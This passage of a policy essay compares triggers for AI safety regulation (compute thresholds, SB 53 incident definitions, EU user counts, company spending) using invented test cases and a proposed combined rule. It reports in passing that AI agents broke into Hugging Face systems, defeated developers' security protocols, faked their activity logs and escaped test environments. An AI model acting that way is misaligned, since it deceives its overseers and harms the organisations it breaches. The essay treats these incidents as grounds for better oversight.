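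That leaves two conditions of the fourth kind in doubt. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, published in late August, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The other condition is still hard to meet, because someone would have to show that a break-in with limited financial damage demonstrated a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.

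McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, gave a different explanation in December, saying that California's own review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, had blamed the 10^26 compute threshold. If so, the models involved were trained with less compute than that, and the definition of an incident was irrelevant. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute. Snow's words fit either explanation, since "threshold" could mean the seriousness of an incident or the size of a model.

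At the same hearing, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. Her remark is just as ambiguous, but if she meant compute, outside estimates contradict her. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, were already above the compute threshold.

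Both explanations could be correct, because a report is mandatory only if the model is large enough and the incident is of a listed kind. But the definition of an incident alone would probably have excluded this case. Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered it. That bill used the same figure of 10^26 operations, so if he is right, the different outcome must come from how the two bills define an incident. Under SB 53's definition, OpenAI would most likely not have had to report the incident even if the threshold had been 10^25.

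The recommendations from the state's review would address both problems. According to the Governor of California's summary, the state would expand incident reporting and set baseline standards for all AI companies. Newsom had ordered the review in September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites agents that worked to defeat their developers' security protocols and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI.

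### A broader incident trigger

The current definition requires a developer to know too much before it reports. The developer may need an investigation to learn whether a model deceived it or whether an event shows a higher risk of catastrophe, but the report is supposed to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a field such as biology or hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control would require a report even if no one was injured. To reduce the burden, a developer could send a short notice first and a full account once it has dealt with the problem.

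OpenAI has asked for a narrower change. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company proposed in August that SB 53 cover models still in training or testing, and that developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face case but not an agent that wipes a customer's files, because deleting data does not expose it.

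Incident reports can reveal failures that are too rare to show up in tests. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in a million uses, and people use it 10 million times a month. A test with 3,000 runs has a 0.3% chance of finding the problem. In real use there will be about ten incidents a month, and if the developer notices one in five of them, it will notice two on average. The chance that it notices at least one is

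1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.86

so the regulator would probably hear about the problem within the first month. This is good enough for lost files or small frauds. For catastrophes the regulator needs reports of near misses, since the first full incident may be the disaster itself.

A reporting duty can also make a developer that monitors its models closely look worse than one that doesn't, because it finds more incidents. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face case in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment. Meta disclosed a case soon afterwards. Other companies' silence is weak evidence that they had no such cases. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. They would also let companies combine and anonymize some of their reports.

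Too many reports would be a problem as well. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California still has to make. With an open-weight model, there may be nobody to file a report, because the developer has no record of what a downloaded copy did and a victim may never learn which model was involved.

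### Counting users

The EU is the only jurisdiction with a compute threshold that also considers how many people use a model. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the European Commission can use to designate a model as having systemic risk when it is below 10^25 FLOP:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
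- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- test results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use
- its effect on the EU market because of its reach
- the number of registered end users

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This threshold is low, at roughly one in 3,000 EU businesses. However, the presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission must still decide whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level, so a serious incident could lead to designation even though Annex XIII doesn't mention incidents.

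The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, relies on user numbers much more heavily. Platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must carry out a yearly assessment of the risks their services create for society and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of global turnover. Services must publish their user numbers every six months, so regulators have a figure to compare with the threshold.

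Lawmakers wrote the Digital Services Act before ChatGPT existed, and chatbots fit it badly. The Act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which doesn't describe a chatbot answering one person in private. A chatbot that searches the web looks more like a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. The Commission then began assessing whether to designate it.

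A user-number threshold applies to the service, whatever model it runs on. If a company replaces a large model with a cheap distilled one, its duties stay the same. This makes user numbers a good trigger for duties aimed at harms that add up over many conversations, such as fraud or bad medical advice. They are a poor trigger for duties aimed at rare and extreme harms, because one customer with a dangerous model is enough to cause them. Popular but harmless services would also cross the threshold, so the duties should be cheap to meet.

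Even for hosted models, the user count depends on who the customer is. A company that builds an app on another company's model may be a single business user with five million customers of its own. A marketplace such as OpenRouter adds another layer between the developer and the people who use the model. The developer can at least see the volume of requests and ask its business customers for their numbers.

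There is no full record of how many people use a downloaded model, because they do not register to run a file on their own computer, and they can pass on copies, compress them or merge them into other models under new names. Suppose a model has 10 million recorded downloads. If 95% of these are repeats by automated systems and each remaining copy serves one person, the model has 500,000 users. If 1,000 of the remaining copies instead belong to companies with 50,000 customers each, it has more than 50 million. A model with 10 million downloads could therefore be far below the threshold of the Digital Services Act or above it.

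Open-weight models have to be tested before release, when there are no users to count. A law could instead look at downloads of a developer's earlier models, and require tests from any developer whose previous open-weight model passed, say, a million downloads. This would predict user numbers only crudely, and it would miss a new developer whose first model becomes popular.

### Regulating the company

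Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers instead of individual models. They suggest yearly spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger, with $1 billion as an example. One reason they give is that training compute has become a worse guide to capability since reasoning models appeared. Another is that much of the risk comes from how a company operates, such as how it protects its research from theft and uses its own models internally.

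The Hugging Face case supports the second argument. One of the models involved had not been released, and the danger came from how OpenAI ran a test. Duties on the company would have applied regardless of how much compute either model took. They would also cover a frontier developer's small and distilled models. A company knows its own budget before it trains anything, so it can tell early whether the law applies. Banking regulators similarly apply stricter supervision to the largest banks rather than to particular loans.

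SB 53 already applies some of this thinking through its revenue test, which a California Assembly committee added to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as covering only a handful of companies. But the test responds slowly for an industry where new models come out every few weeks. It uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose yearly revenue first passes $500 million in March 2027 will not count as large until January 2028.

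Spending responds faster but is harder to define. A company could book the cost of AI research as product development, or rent chips from an investor at a discount. Foreign developers are a bigger problem, since an American regulator could hardly check a Chinese company's research budget. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 article notes that DeepSeek's models were below California's compute threshold, although in US government tests they had been far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

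Legislators can also pick developers by rank. Senator Becker's SB 27 targets the five fastest-moving AI companies, and California's emergency services office would adjust their limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). This keeps the number of regulated companies fixed, but the sixth company is left unregulated even if it is only slightly behind, and the state needs a reliable way to measure which companies are moving fastest.

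None of these tests covers a small firm with a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, and at that rate the compute for a biology model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000. Its developer could stay far below every revenue or spending threshold in use or under discussion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is a good way to choose whom to supervise closely as long as the most dangerous work takes a lot of money, but that may not be true for biology models.

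### Four cases

The following cases are invented, but each resembles a problem discussed earlier.

- **Frontier model.** A large AI company trains it with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to tens of thousands of businesses.
- **Distilled model.** A small company trains it with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP on the outputs of a teacher that took 9.6 × 10^25, and releases the weights. It has millions of downloads.
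- **Biology model.** A startup with ten employees trains it on DNA sequences with 2 × 10^23 FLOP and releases the weights. It could help an expert design a more dangerous virus.
- **Large harmless model.** A retailer with billions in revenue trains a general model inefficiently, with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It is far behind the frontier and has few users.

A good rule would cover the first three and leave the fourth alone.

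| Trigger | Frontier model | Distilled model | Biology model | Large harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No | Yes |
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps |
| Developer's training runs added up, as in the Seveso sum | Probably | No | No | Yes |
| Biology threshold of 10^23 FLOP | No | No | Yes | No |
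| Distilled from a model above 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | No | No |
| Capability test | Yes | Perhaps | If the test suits it | No |
| Propensity test for agents | Perhaps | Released version only | No | No |
| Listed new use, including release of weights | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Incident as defined in SB 53 | No | No | No | No |
| Incident at any size, without injury | After the event | If someone can trace it | If someone can trace it | No |
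| 10,000 business users | Yes | Nobody can count them | No | No |
| 45 million monthly users | Perhaps | Nobody can count them | No | No |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The American threshold of 10^26 gets all four cases wrong, partly because they are hard cases. It would do better on an ordinary sample of models. Capability tests come closest to the right answers, but someone first has to decide that a ten-person startup's model needs testing, and then use a test designed for DNA models, because a chatbot benchmark would not measure the model's capabilities.

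### A combined rule

A law could use compute and spending to identify early who is building large models, and use other triggers to cover the models that these miss. The figures below are only a starting point. LawAI compares such numbers to a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, which is somewhat arbitrary but still useful.

| Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|
| Planned training run above 10^25 FLOP, or more than $100 million a year spent on AI research and development | Notify the regulator before training; short screening test before release |
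| Biology model above 10^23 FLOP, or model distilled from one that required notice | Short screening test before release |
| Worrying result in the screening test | Full tests of capability and, for agents, propensity, with safeguards based on the results |
| Break-in, loss of control, theft of weights or serious harm, at any size of model | Brief notice within 72 hours and a full report later; the regulator can order tests |
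| Hosted service with 10,000 business users or 45 million monthly users | Yearly assessment of common harms, such as fraud |

Under this rule, the frontier model's developer gives notice before training, and full tests then determine the safeguards. The retailer also gives notice, but its model passes the screen, so the retailer has no further duties. The biology model gets a screen designed for sequence models before anyone can download it.

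The distilled model is the most difficult of the four. Its developer may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher, so the regulator would have to publish a list of models that count as teachers. A developer that hides its use of a teacher would avoid the screen, and the regulator might learn about the model only after an incident.

Suppose 100 models a year require notice and another 200 fall under the biology and distillation rules. If every model gets a $100,000 screen and one in ten also needs a $1 million full review, testing costs $60 million a year. Fully reviewing all 300 would cost $300 million. These figures are guesses, and they leave out the cost of staff to read incident reports and the companies' own compliance costs.

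The burden would also be uneven. A $100,000 screen would add little to the cost of a frontier training run, but it equals about 70% of the compute cost of the biology model. Unless the state paid, some university groups and startups would stop releasing models, including useful ones. Those developers would have good reason to object, as would companies that build on open weights.

Sacks would presumably object to the 10^25 FLOP figure, though a notice and a short screen are much lighter than the duties he has criticized. Others would see a barrier to competition. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposed monitoring rules could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A year earlier, OpenAI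 (2025) had asked California to exempt smaller developers. The combined rule exempts most of them, but it cannot exempt them all and still cover the biology model.

Large developers might resist the incident rule more than the tests, because it would force them to disclose embarrassing failures before they fully understood them. Confidential reports would reduce this concern but leave the public less informed. Privacy groups could object that hosting companies would have to examine more of their customers' conversations to detect incidents. Supporters of AB 1 would probably find the rule too weak, since it wouldn't place permanent outside evaluators inside the largest companies.

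Enforcement against foreign developers would remain weak. A state can fine a company that does business in its territory, but it has little power over a developer abroad that posts a distilled model online and sells nothing. It could require local hosting companies to check for a screening result before they offer the model, but people could still download the weights from a foreign site.
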